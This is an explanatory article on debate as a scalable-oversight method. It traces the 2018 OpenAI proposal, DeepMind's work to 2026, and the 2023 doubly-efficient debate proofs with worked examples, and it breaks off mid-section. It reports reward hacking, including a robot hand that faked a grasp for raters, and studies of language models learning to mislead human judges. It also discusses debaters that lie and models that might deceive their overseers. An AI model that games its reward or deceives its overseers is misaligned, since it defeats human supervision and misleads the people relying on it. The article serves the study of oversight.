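# Debate as DeepMind's 2023 proposal for supervising AI beyond human feedback

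## Human feedback, its limits, and the proposal to use debate

Debate is a proposed method for training and supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue about an answer before a weaker judge, usually a person, and training rewards the system the judge sides with. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving later moved to Google DeepMind, where he returned to the idea with two colleagues. Their November 2023 paper, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), proves that, under stated assumptions, a person can decide which of two competing systems is right about a long task by judging one step of it.

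Both papers start from a weakness in the usual way of training language models, which relies on people to recognise good output.

### Training on human ratings

Developers usually train models on human judgments through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides it into three steps. First, people look at a model's outputs, typically two at a time, and mark the one they prefer. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to imitate those preferences, so that it can score new outputs without a person. Finally, they adjust the original model until its outputs score highly on average, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. In practice, they repeat these steps several times.

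Human feedback is appealing because people can often recognise good work that they could not produce or define. Irving and his co-authors give the example of a simulated robot doing a backflip. Anyone can see whether it landed, even though few people could control its joints. By 2023 developers were using RLHF to fine-tune GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2-Chat. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) still lists RLHF as a common choice, alongside reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which another model supplies the reward.

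A reward model learns what raters approve of, which matches what is good only if the raters make no mistakes. When raters mistake bad answers for good ones, training pushes the AI towards those bad answers because they receive as much reward as good ones. Casper and colleagues describe a robotic hand that was supposed to learn to grasp an object. The raters watched two-dimensional renderings, and the hand learned to place itself between the viewer and the object, where it appeared to be grasping it. This is an example of reward hacking, in which an AI learns to obtain high reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task well.

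Better camera angles would have fixed the robot hand problem, and more time or better pay can reduce some rater mistakes, but not all. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checked a model's summaries of passages with no time limit and still missed over half of the critical errors. They class this as a fundamental limit of RLHF, meaning that no improvement within the method can remove it, and they expect it to get worse as models become more capable than the people rating them. In a later DeepMind study, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern about systems only slightly better than humans.

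It is harder to say how strongly ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tried to measure this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write short programs, then had people judge the results, with at most three minutes per answer and ten per program. After RLHF, the share of outputs that raters approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the setup, while the share that were correct barely changed. On the question-answering task, with a reward model built for that task, raters accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0% before RLHF.

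Those numbers are now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and concluded that major bugs, which made the training setup unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit, may account for much of the result. When they fixed the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, which seems to follow from how the reward is defined. But the 2024 figures are a poor guide to the effect's size in practice.

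### A contract with a misplaced comma

Even when raters are competent and honest, human feedback can fail because there is too much for them to read. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors use the example of a language model that drafts a law or a legal contract. No program can check such a document, because its terms refer to things in the world and, in the worst case, a court has to decide what they mean. An error in a single character can also be very expensive. *Lockheed's $70M comma* (CNNfn, 1999) describes a real case, first reported by the Financial Times, in which a misplaced comma altered the inflation-adjustment formula in a sales contract for military transport aircraft. Inflation then rose less than expected, the customer insisted on the contract as written, and Lockheed Martin faced a loss of $70 million.

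Using RLHF to train a model to write contracts would therefore require an expert to read every line of a draft carefully to label one training example, and training takes a great many examples. The developer needs a way to get a trustworthy verdict on the whole contract while the expert reads only a few sentences, and the number of sentences should stay about the same as contracts get longer.

### Scalable oversight

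Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. Casper and colleagues define it as the ability to supervise models effectively with limited resources and bandwidth. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, include the usual remedy in their definition. They define scalable oversight as the design of training protocols that use the growing power of AI systems to help people supervise those systems.

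Debate is one of several such remedies. In recursive reward modelling, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, developers build a hierarchy of reward models in which each level supervises the one below and human judgement anchors the top. In iterated amplification, a person who cannot answer a question splits it into smaller ones, lets the model answer those, combines the answers, and trains the model on the result so that it can help with harder questions next time. In a third approach, a model writes critiques of an output, and a person reads them before rating the output. According to earlier work cited in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, larger models are better critics, but their outputs are also harder to criticise.

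A critique may itself be wrong in a way the person cannot see, and then someone has to criticise the critique. Irving and his colleagues arrived at debate by continuing this process, so that each critique can be criticised in turn.

### The 2018 game

Two agents, conventionally called Alice and Bob, see a question and each give an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss. Both agents can be copies of one model that learns by playing against itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go. After training, the developers don't need to hold the debate, because they only want the opening answer.

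The paper illustrates debate with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would choose Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. This would win her the game if Bob had no answer, but he knows of an expedited service that takes two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because Bali was evidently a good enough answer to Alaska.

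The complete case for and against each destination would be an enormous tree of points, replies and replies to replies. The debate follows only one branch of that tree, but the branch is informative because both players chose it. If Alice had a better reply at any point, she would have used it. Similarly, a weak Go player can tell which of two professionals is stronger by watching one game and looking at the final score, without understanding the moves.

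Debate depends on a claim by Irving and colleagues that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If so, an agent that lies should expect to lose, and the best strategy is to tell the truth convincingly and watch for the opponent's errors. They treated the claim as an empirical one that might hold in some settings and fail in others. They worried that people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, that some debates may depend on concepts the judge does not have, and that an agent much stronger than its opponent may be able to tell lies the opponent cannot refute. They also admitted that training a very capable system to be convincing sounds dangerous. They replied that ordinary reinforcement learning can also teach a system to fool its reward function, and that debate at least gives a second system a reason to expose the deception.

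### How far a weak judge can reach

To show that the game could work in principle, the 2018 paper borrows from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. It models the human judge as a simple algorithm *H* that reads a statement and answers true or false. *H* has to run in polynomial time, the field's usual standard for "feasible", which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The debaters may have unlimited computing power.

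If *H* answers questions on its own, it can handle the class called P, the problems that are easy to solve. If a single AI system proposes solutions and *H* only checks them, the reach extends to NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check. This is roughly the position of RLHF. With an opponent who can object, the question becomes whether Alice has a claim that survives every objection Bob could raise, and each further round adds another layer:

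∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …)

In words, Alice has a first statement about the question *q* such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a second statement, and so on, until at the end *H* says yes. When the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These include perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns, and simulating a physical process for an exponential number of steps.

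Counting primes shows how such a weak judge can settle a hard question. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 2ⁿ. Alice gives a total and a count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of the half-counts must be false, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half, Bob points again, and after about *n* rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge does some addition and subtraction along the way, then checks whether that number is prime. For a range of about a million, this takes twenty rounds. If Alice tells the truth from the start, she cannot lose, because Bob never finds a false half to point to.

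Irving and his co-authors call these results analogies and do not expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They infer from the results that the judge's weakness need not limit the system.

### The digit experiment

The only formal experiment in the paper uses MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digit images. The judge is a small neural network that sees only four or six bright pixels of an image. The two debaters see the whole image. One argues for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they take turns revealing pixels, which they cannot fake. The experiment gives the debaters more information than the judge as a substitute for better reasoning, as many later experiments with text have also done.

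| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest side wins, liar free to change its claim | Honest side wins, liar tied to one claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

For the last column, the researchers played nine games per image, one for each possible false digit, and gave the image to the honest debater only if the honest debater won all nine. Even under this strict rule, having to name the lie in advance made the liar much less successful. Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The researchers attributed this to a rule that let debaters reveal only bright pixels, so an honest debater could not show the judge a dark gap where an 8 would have had a stroke.

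The experiment provides suggestive but narrow evidence for debate. The researchers decided in advance which debater would be honest, and they did not train either one. A search program chose the moves by trying out thousands of continuations and using the judge network itself to evaluate how each would end. The results therefore show that honesty has the advantage in this game when both sides play close to their best. They don't show whether training would lead two models to play that way, or what would happen if debaters used sentences, which can be false, instead of pixels.

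### What the honest side can afford

The search program could play the digit game well because the game is tiny. In the prime-counting debate, the judge has very little work to do, but the debaters have a lot. Alice has to know how many primes there are below 2ⁿ to answer truthfully, and Bob has to know it too to find the false half. The best method cited in the 2018 paper takes on the order of 2^(*n*/2) steps. For numbers 200 binary digits long, that is about 10³⁰ steps, far beyond any computer. The theorem still holds because it assumes the debaters have unlimited computation, which is one of the simplifications that Irving and colleagues said later theory would have to remove.

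This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to train real models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the earlier theory, which proved that honesty wins under perfect play, left open whether actual models could carry out the honest strategy efficiently. It also left open whether limits on computation would favour the dishonest side, since a liar might win simply because the refutation takes too much work to find. Nor did the theory have a good way to check a process that involves chance, because a liar could pick the random outcomes so that every step looked plausible but the end result was wildly improbable. The 2023 paper set out to design debates that the honest side can win with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computation.

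## The place of debate in DeepMind's plans around 2023

Geoffrey Irving, who wrote the 2023 paper with two others, led DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team until the end of that year. The team had been working towards debate since at least 2022 but had not yet built a full debate system, and the researchers pursuing it were frank about how much was still missing. DeepMind had not promised to train its products using debate.

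### "Make AI critique itself"

In May 2022 Irving and Rohin Shah advertised jobs on two DeepMind safety teams. The Alignment Team, which Shah led by 2023, tried out many ideas for preventing AI systems from knowingly acting against their designers' wishes. Irving's team picked a few promising approaches and tried to make them work on the strongest models available. It aimed to get those models to do what people want, even when people have trouble working out what that is.

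The post summed up the Scalable Alignment Team's approach as "make AI critique itself". Shah and Irving worried about raters' mistakes and about two other ways training on human judgments could fail. A model might give good answers for bad reasons that nobody sees, and even a model that reasons well in training might go wrong in a new situation.

Shah and Irving wanted raters to have advice from human experts and from the models themselves, which should explain their reasoning, cite evidence and argue against themselves when wrong. They also wanted ways to make a model's explanations match its real reasoning, as well as red-teaming, a deliberate search for failures that ordinary use does not reveal. They did not expect any of these to be enough alone. A model's good explanation may be a justification made up after the fact, and a faithful record of its reasoning might run to terabytes, so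 someone would still have to find the part worth reading.

The post described debate as "an example proposal" for helping raters, since the opponents' moves would lead the judge to the part worth reading. Shah and Irving expected the final system to differ from pure debate in many ways, and they thought the correct interpretation was "agents should critique themselves", which covers a wide range of schemes. But they presented their recent safety papers as steps towards the larger plan, and wrote that they "continue to build out towards debate and generalizations".

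### The pieces Irving was assembling

Two months later, Filan (2022) began the interview *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* by asking Irving what had happened to debate. Irving said he was still "building up towards it". He had not implemented the full system, with long arguments over many rounds, and his team had done parts of it but had not shared them. He thought most of the important questions were still open, including whether debate would work at all. He was fairly confident only that future models would critique themselves in some way.

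Irving explained that a debate can stop when the two sides reach a fact that the judge can check. If those facts were limited to common knowledge, debaters could settle very few questions. GopherCite, a DeepMind model that supports its answers with quotations from sources, was meant to widen the range of facts on which a debate could end. It also let people ask about anything, which Irving considered a more realistic test than his earlier work at OpenAI on summarising articles.

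The red-teaming paper, like debate, used machines to find flaws. One language model writes as many as a million questions that might make another model answer badly, and a classifier flags the answers that look bad. The classifier can raise many false alarms, because people or some slower process can check what it flags, but it must not miss many bad answers. Shah and Irving had suggested in their post that red-teaming could also become part of the training game through cross-examination, in which a debater tests how its opponent would have behaved in other circumstances.

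In the 2018 game, the judge says nothing until the end. Irving had come to think that the judge had to be able to ask questions and say what they currently believed, so that an honest debater could correct a misunderstanding in time. Filan worried that debaters would learn enough from this to manipulate the judge. Irving replied that he would not feel safe with a malicious debater whose only handicap was a poor understanding of people, so the rules of the game had to make honesty the winning strategy.

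This reply assumes that the models are playing the game. Irving said that many safety researchers worry about whether a model would simply ignore it and deceive its overseers. He mostly worked on the next problem, how to get the most out of the game if models do roughly try to explain themselves. He agreed with Filan that such work could make AI more capable as well as safer, since it gets more useful behaviour out of a weak human signal, but he had decided to accept that risk.

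### The 2023 strategy and the work under way

In March 2023 a member of the Alignment Team shared slides from a talk on the team's strategy given to SERI MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. The speaker cautioned that the talk represented the team's views but that DeepMind had not officially endorsed it, and that it was incomplete and still a work in progress.

The first part of the strategy was building aligned models, which included scalable oversight, with Sparrow and debate as the two examples. The second was detecting models with dangerous properties, using cross-examination, tests of dangerous capabilities and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The speaker then listed what each team was working on. Irving's team had three projects: Sparrow, process-based feedback and red-teaming. Debate was not listed. The list left out some people doing relevant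 work, so someone may still have been working on the theory that became the November paper, but it suggests that most of the team's visible effort was on other work.

Sparrow was a chatbot for answering factual questions. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) built it from DeepMind's Chinchilla language model and trained it with a more detailed form of RLHF. They wrote 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice", and asked people to try to make the chatbot break one rule at a time. They used those conversations to train a reward model to predict rule violations, and trained other reward models to predict which answers people preferred. Sparrow could also search Google, and the raters saw its answer alongside the passage it had found.

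When people tried to make Sparrow break a rule, they succeeded in 8% of conversations. When it gave evidence for a factual answer, raters found the answer plausible and supported 78% of the time. But Glaese and colleagues noted that raters often lacked the knowledge or context to tell whether a statement followed from the evidence. Sparrow had no opponent to point out a misleading quotation. The researchers suggested that debate could be added later, with agents arguing for and against their own earlier answers to help the person decide.

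Process-based feedback rewards a model for the steps of its reasoning, while outcome-based feedback rewards it only for the final answer. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two on school maths problems. Both produced similar numbers of correct final answers, but they differed in how often the reasoning behind those answers was faulty. When reinforcement learning rewarded models only for correct final answers, at least 12.4% of the solutions that reached the right answer contained a mistake. The figure was 3.8% for a model trained on human-written solutions and people's judgments of individual steps.

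Those percentages are imprecise. The first figure fell to 2.1% if both raters had to agree that a step was wrong, and rose to 22.8% if one rater was enough. A cheaper method also achieved most of the improvement. The researchers trained a reward model only on whether final answers were correct and used its scores as the reward, which reduced mistakes to 5.5%.

In this study, human annotators were given a correct solution and marked the first serious mistake in the model's version. This is practical for a few lines of arithmetic, but it would not work for the contract in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example, which has no correct version to compare with. Debate also involves finding the faulty step, but the opponent has to find it.

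Irving co-authored both the Sparrow and the process-based feedback papers, so they fit his description of building up to debate in pieces. But neither study had two models argue against each other before a judge, and DeepMind does not appear to have published any debate experiments of its own in 2023. When its safety team later reviewed its main work from 2023 and the first part of 2024, the only debate work it included was the November theory paper and a set of experiments from 2024.

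### What Shah expected from debate

Shah gave his view of debate in *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, an 80,000 Hours interview published in June 2023. Asked which of DeepMind's safety work he was enthusiastic about, he started with scalable oversight and gave Sparrow as the example. He liked working out how to get the strongest current models to do what people want, because it tests methods that might matter later.

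Debate came up when the interviewer asked whether raters' mistakes would teach a model to deceive them. Shah said it depends on whether an explanation would change the rater's mind. Sometimes a model could explain the rater's bias and why another answer was better. Debate is an attempt to get models to give such explanations, and Shah called it "the sort of thing that we're trying to build up to at DeepMind".

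In other cases people would keep making the mistake even after hearing the explanation, so debate could not correct it. Shah thought this would probably happen to some extent. A model that was otherwise trying to help might then learn to fudge a few answers because training rewarded it. He would still count that as a success, but was very unsure whether things would turn out that way.

### The people and teams after 2023

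Irving left DeepMind in December 2023, the month after the debate paper came out. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, announced in February that Irving would join the UK government's AI Safety Institute as a research director, and Irving started in April. The institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, according to a note on Irving's *Why I joined AISI*, and he became its chief scientist. Debate research that he did there belongs to the institute, not to DeepMind.

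In *Reflections on AISI* Irving wrote that when he left, he thought he was giving up technical safety research to advise on policy. He had believed that most of the safety research he wanted to do was better done inside an AI company, with access to the largest models. He later called this "a bad take" and argued that company safety teams tend to stick to a fairly narrow set of strategies. In 2026 he set out to found a nonprofit for alignment research, which he and his colleagues launched as Sequent and soon renamed Resolution. He planned a portfolio of approaches because he did not think any single one was very likely to work.

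By August 2024, DeepMind's Alignment and Scalable Alignment teams had merged into the AGI Safety and Alignment Team. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do.) Its researchers began to call scalable oversight "amplified oversight", because "scalable" could also suggest supervising very large numbers of cases. Amplified oversight was one of the team's three main bets, and debate was a large part of it. *Google Deepmind*, a page from an outside survey of AI safety work, lists Jonah Brown-Cohen, the first author of the 2023 paper, among DeepMind's safety researchers.

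In February 2025, when Google DeepMind was hiring again, Shah listed six things he hoped the merged team would achieve by the end of the year, and he expected it to achieve four or five of them. One was to show that "some flavor of debate outperforms strong baselines in a realistic, challenging task". The one unrealistic feature he allowed was training feedback from a deliberately weak source. He also described the debate work as a series of "roofshots", meaning useful advances that depend more on good execution than on a breakthrough.

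That was a team's goal, and the company's public statements were less specific. In April 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) presented amplified oversight as its way of training AI systems to pursue the right goals. It defined this as being able to tell whether an AI's answers are good or bad, which debate might help with. The Decoder, reporting on DeepMind's plans for AGI safety that year, described debate as one approach the company was exploring. Within the safety team, Shah generally let researchers choose their own projects if they could persuade him that the work was valuable and find enough collaborators. Debate could fairly be called "DeepMind's route" in the sense that its oversight researchers kept choosing it, but the company had not committed to it.

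Shah has little faith in company commitments. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him in December 2025, he thinks the safety community should stop pursuing them. He thinks the larger problem is getting safety work implemented amid an AI company's competing demands.

In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) reported that debate by then took up most of the Amplified Oversight team's effort. They had not yet published the recent experiments, so the result Shah had hoped for by the end of 2025 was still not public. DeepMind's study of training by debate followed in August.

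The wider safety team had meanwhile moved towards work that Google could use immediately. Shah and Farquhar described systems for monitoring AI agents inside the company, and probes that detect misuse of Gemini from the model's internal activity. They described debate only as research and did not report that Google had used it to train any released model.

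## Theory: checking a long task by judging one step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras asked how much work it takes to settle a disagreement about a long task when some of its steps need human judgement. They needed exact definitions of a task and a debate to count the work done by the person and by the honest AI system.

### A task as a program that consults people

Brown-Cohen and colleagues model a task as a program *M* that takes an input *x*, runs for *T* steps and answers yes or no. At any step, the program can ask an oracle a yes-or-no question, which the oracle answers without revealing its reasoning. The oracle represents human judgement and anything else the program can learn only by asking or looking, such as a search result or a sensor reading. For a language model, the program is a set of instructions in ordinary language, and the steps are the text the model writes as it follows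 them.

For example, a researcher doing a literature review has 1,024 studies and wants to exclude any with a clear flaw in its method. Deciding whether a flaw is clear takes judgement, so the program asks the oracle one question about each study. It goes down the list and adds one to a tally whenever the answer is "include". At the end it answers yes if the tally has reached 613. With one step per study, *T* is 1,024.

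A transcript records such a run, with one entry for each step and the answer as the last entry. Each entry depends on only a small part of what came before. For instance, the tally after study 700 depends only on the tally after study 699 and the judgement on study 700, so anyone can check it without reading the rest of the transcript. Both protocols below use this property.

They also assume that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. People do not, and Brown-Cohen and his co-authors deal with varying answers in a separate theorem.

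### What a debate has to guarantee

The debaters are again Alice and Bob (*A* and *B* in the paper), but now Alice always argues that the answer is yes and Bob that it is no. The judge decides by applying a fixed set of rules and can ask the oracle questions along the way.

When one of the debaters, Alice or Bob, consults the oracle, the model predicts what a person would say, using what it learned in training, but when the judge consults it, a real person answers. Training therefore requires people to answer only the judge's questions, however many predictions the debaters make. In the conference version of the paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues stress that they do not assume the debaters will report their predictions honestly.

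They describe a debate protocol by three quantities: the time an honest debater needs, the time the judge needs, and the number *q* of questions the judge puts to the oracle. The protocol decides a class of problems with completeness *c* and soundness *s* if it meets two conditions:

- **Completeness.** If the correct answer is yes and Alice follows the protocol, the judge decides yes with probability at least *c*, whatever Bob does.
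- **Soundness.** If the correct answer is no and Bob follows the protocol, the judge decides yes with probability at most *s*, whatever Alice does.

The definition requires *c* to be above one half and *s* below it. When the oracle's answers never vary, *c* is 1 and *s* is 0, so the honest debater always wins. When the answers vary by chance, a fixed gap between *c* and *s* is enough, because the judge can repeat the debate and take the majority verdict.

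The words "whatever Bob does" include anything Bob could do with unlimited computing time, whereas the honest debater has to win within its stated time. Without that limit, a protocol could satisfy the definition even if the honest debater needed an infeasible amount of computation, as in the prime-counting debate. If the definition limited the dishonest debater's computing time, the guarantee would no longer hold once a model became capable enough to exceed the limit, which would make it a poor guarantee for a method meant to supervise systems more capable than their judges.

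The 2018 paper treated the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie as something to test, while the new definition makes it a property that a protocol either has or lacks. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors call a debate doubly efficient when both the honest debater and the judge can do their parts with limited computation. The honest debater's time must be polynomial in the length of the problem. The judge's time may grow only linearly with the length of the problem and of a single question to the oracle, and the number of such questions should ideally stay constant however long the task is.

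The definition also describes a zero-sum game that developers could use for training. If the answer is yes, Alice has a computationally feasible strategy that wins with probability at least *c* against every opponent. If the answer is no, Bob has one that wins with probability at least 1 − *s*. Whichever debater has the correct answer can therefore expect more reward than its opponent by playing this strategy. The theorems prove that the strategy exists, but not that training will find it.

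In the 2018 proposal, developers could stop holding debates after training. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors would keep holding debates while people use the model, but without a human judge. They would trust Alice's output unless Bob points out a flaw.

### Why one AI system is not enough

Complexity theorists already had ways for a weak judge to check the work of a powerful, untrustworthy prover, the party that tries to convince the judge. The result IP = PSPACE shows that a single prover answering a judge's randomised questions can establish the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class that the 2018 paper reached with two debaters. The PCP theorem shows how to rewrite a proof so that a judge who reads three randomly chosen bits has a reasonable chance of catching an error. These methods need no opponent, so Bob would be unnecessary if they worked for contracts and literature reviews.

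These results hold when the judge has the full code of the computation. Their proofs translate the computation into equations between polynomials, which spreads a single error so widely that a random check is likely to find it. A black box has no formula to translate. In *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory*, Fortnow argues that this reliance on algebra is why the results fail when a computation consults an oracle.

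Chang, Chor and colleagues (1997), in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False*, proved that IP and PSPACE differ for almost all oracles. They considered whether an oracle answers yes to an odd or even number of the questions of a given length. A program with enough time can find out by asking every question and counting the yes answers. A judge with limited time can ask only a tiny fraction, so there must be some question it almost never asks. Reversing the oracle's answer to that question turns an odd count into an even one, but the judge can notice the change only in the rare runs when it asks that question. A prover who argues as before that the count is odd will therefore be almost as convincing, although the claim is now false.

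The same reasoning applies to the literature review. Suppose a single AI system claims that an odd number of the 1,024 studies qualify, and the judge can have people assess at most ten of them. At least one study then has at most a 10 in 1,024 chance, about 1%, of being assessed. Suppose also that the judge accepts the claim two times out of three when it is true. If people's verdict on that one study were reversed, the claim would be false, but the judge would still accept it more than 65% of the time. Asking the AI system better questions does not help, because it can give the same answers it would give if the claim were true.

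Bob solves this problem because he can predict the judgement on every study, find the one Alice has wrong and name it. More provers on Alice's side would not help. Chang and his co-authors extended their result to proof systems with several provers who cannot talk to one another and all try to convince the judge of the same thing. Bob helps because, unlike those provers, he gains by exposing Alice's mistake.

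The PCP theorem fails with an oracle Fortnow constructed, which can hide a single yes among an enormous number of possible questions. The right question is longer than the part of the proof the judge may read, so no proof can direct the judge to it. This failure is more sensitive to the details of the model. Jutla, Patthak and Rudra, in *On the Relativization of Probabilistically Checkable Proofs*, found that one main part of the PCP proof still holds with an oracle, and they attributed this to how the model lets the judge consult the oracle.

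These results are about black boxes in general. IP and PSPACE remain equal for some specially chosen oracles, and human judgement is far from random, so the proofs don't rule out a method that uses one AI system and exploits regularities in how people judge. But the known single-prover methods, unlike debate between two competing AI systems, need an exact description of the computation, and no one can write human judgement as code.

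Using competition this way predates *AI safety via debate*. Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian studied two competing provers with unlimited computing power in 1997. *Refereed delegation of computation* describes a weak client that hands a computation to several servers and gets the correct result as long as one of them is honest. *Refereed Learning* (2025) extends that work to judging the quality of black-box models. It finds that a learner can judge them more accurately and with fewer resources by consulting two competing provers, one of them honest.

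### Halving the disagreement

The first protocol in the 2023 paper resembles the prime-counting debate of 2018. It uses snapshots of the program, which the paper calls configurations. A snapshot contains the program's position in its instructions and the contents of its memory, which is everything needed to resume the run from that point. In the literature review, a snapshot is just the number of the last study processed and the tally so far, because everyone has the list of studies.

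Alice begins by claiming that the run ends in a particular snapshot with the answer yes. Then:

1. Alice gives the snapshot at the midpoint of the disputed stretch.
2. Bob accuses her of lying about either the first half or the second half.
3. The accused half becomes the disputed stretch, and they repeat the first two steps until it contains a single step of the program.
4. The judge checks that every snapshot Alice gave is a valid one and that the last disputed step is correct. If that step needs human judgement, the judge asks the oracle.

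(As printed, the paper's specification continues with the half that Bob did not accuse. This must be a slip, because the proof works only if they continue with the accused half.)

Suppose the true tally for the 1,024 studies is 612, so the correct answer is no. Alice claims 613 by counting study 700, which people would exclude. With invented tallies, the debate could go like this:

| Round | Alice's tally at the midpoint | True tally there | Studies still in dispute |
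|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 after study 512 | 300 | 513 to 1,024 |
| 2 | 456 after study 768 | 455 | 513 to 768 |
| 3 | 377 after study 640 | 377 | 641 to 768 |
| 4 | 417 after study 704 | 416 | 641 to 704 |
| 5 | 397 after study 672 | 397 | 673 to 704 |
| 6 | 407 after study 688 | 407 | 689 to 704 |
| 7 | 412 after study 696 | 412 | 697 to 704 |
| 8 | 415 after study 700 | 414 | 697 to 700 |
| 9 | 413 after study 698 | 413 | 699 to 700 |
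| 10 | 414 after study 699 | 414 | 700 |

Bob compares each of Alice's tallies with his own. If they match, he says the error is in the second half, and if they differ, he says it is in the first. After ten rounds, Alice has committed to a tally of 414 before study 700 and 415 after it, so she has to defend including that study. A person reads study 700 and decides to exclude it, so Alice loses without anyone having to judge the other 1,023 studies.

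Alice could have told a different lie in round 1. Had she given 310 as the tally after study 512, her count for the first half would have been 10 too high and her count for the second half 9 too low. Bob could then have challenged either half and won. No midpoint tally makes both halves true, because two true halves would add up to the true total.

The paper proves soundness essentially as follows. If the program's answer is no, Alice's claim about the whole run is false. If a claim about any stretch of the run is false, so is the claim about at least one of its halves, whatever midpoint Alice gives. Bob runs the program, finds a false half and challenges it. By repeating this, he reaches a single false step, which the judge rejects. Alice can use unlimited computing power to choose where to put the error, but she cannot produce a run that is correct at every step and ends with the wrong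 answer, because the program has only one correct run.

The proof of completeness covers the case where the answer is yes. Alice runs the program once and reports the true snapshots. Whichever halves Bob challenges, Alice's claims about them are true, so the last one passes the judge's check.

By Theorem 5.1, if the program uses an amount *S* of memory, the honest debater needs O(*T* log *T*) time, and the judge needs O(*S* log *T*) time and asks the oracle O(1) questions. The O notation leaves out constant factors, so O(1) means a number that does not grow with the task. Alice has to run the program only once. Bob may have to rerun the disputed stretch in every round, but it halves each time, so his reruns total fewer than 2*T* steps. The additional factor of log *T* comes from keeping track of the program's position. The judge looks at about log *T* snapshots, each of size *S*, and checks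 one step.

The judge's time grows with *S* in debate, but with *S*² in the best single-prover protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues knew of. They say that protocol is also much more complicated and does not work with a black box. In the review, doubling the number of studies adds just one round to the debate, and a person still judges one study.

Halving is less attractive for tasks that need a lot of memory. The review's snapshots are small because the program can discard each study after counting it. A program that checks a contract for consistency may have to store the definitions and obligations from every earlier clause. Its snapshots could be as long as the contract, and the judge would have to look through about log *T* of them.

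### Cross-examination

In ordinary debate, a debater can fit each answer to everything said so far. Cross-examination removes this advantage by letting the participants question copies of a debater that cannot communicate with each other. The copies of a lying debater then have to give consistent answers without knowing what the others have been asked.

Cross-examination comes from work at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, described in *Writeup* by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues. Irving was one of the main researchers. It was used partly to stop debaters from leaving a term ambiguous and choosing its meaning only after the opponent had attacked one interpretation. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors note that cross-examination also extends what debate can decide in theory, from PSPACE to NEXP if the debaters have unlimited computing power. NEXP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer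 can check in exponential time.

This is easy to do with language models. A developer can run several copies of the same model or, with less compute, remove the debate's earlier messages from one model's context before asking it a question. No one can make a human witness forget the previous question this way.

The definition of cross-examination in the 2023 paper includes another permission, which is that the judge need not read the whole debate and may look up selected parts of it. The protocol for Theorem 5.3 relies mainly on this:

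1. Alice writes out the entire transcript of the run.
2. Bob names one entry that he says is wrong and the earlier entries on which it depends.
3. The judge reads only those entries and checks whether the named one follows from the others, asking the oracle if necessary. If the entry is correct, Alice wins. Otherwise, Bob wins.

In the literature review, Alice writes down all 1,024 judgments and running tallies. Bob names study 700 directly, with no halving, and a person judges that study. Alice cannot revise her record in response to Bob's objection, because she committed to every entry before he spoke.

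But Bob has to name the entry where Alice made the mistake, the one for study 700. All of her tallies from then on are one too high, although each of the 324 later entries follows correctly from the one before. If Bob challenged the tally after study 800, the judge would see that Alice had assessed that study correctly and added it correctly, and Bob would lose. The judge checks only whether a step follows from Alice's own earlier entries and never learns the true tally.

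Whenever Alice claims the wrong answer, her transcript must contain a mistake of this kind. If each entry followed correctly from the ones before it, starting from the true input, the transcript would be the program's actual run and would end with the correct answer. An honest Bob runs the program himself and names the first entry in her transcript that does not follow. If Alice is honest, every entry is correct, so the judge would accept any entry Bob names.

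Write *l* for the length of one question to the oracle. In the literature review, this is roughly the length of a study with the instructions for judging it. The two protocols then compare as follows:

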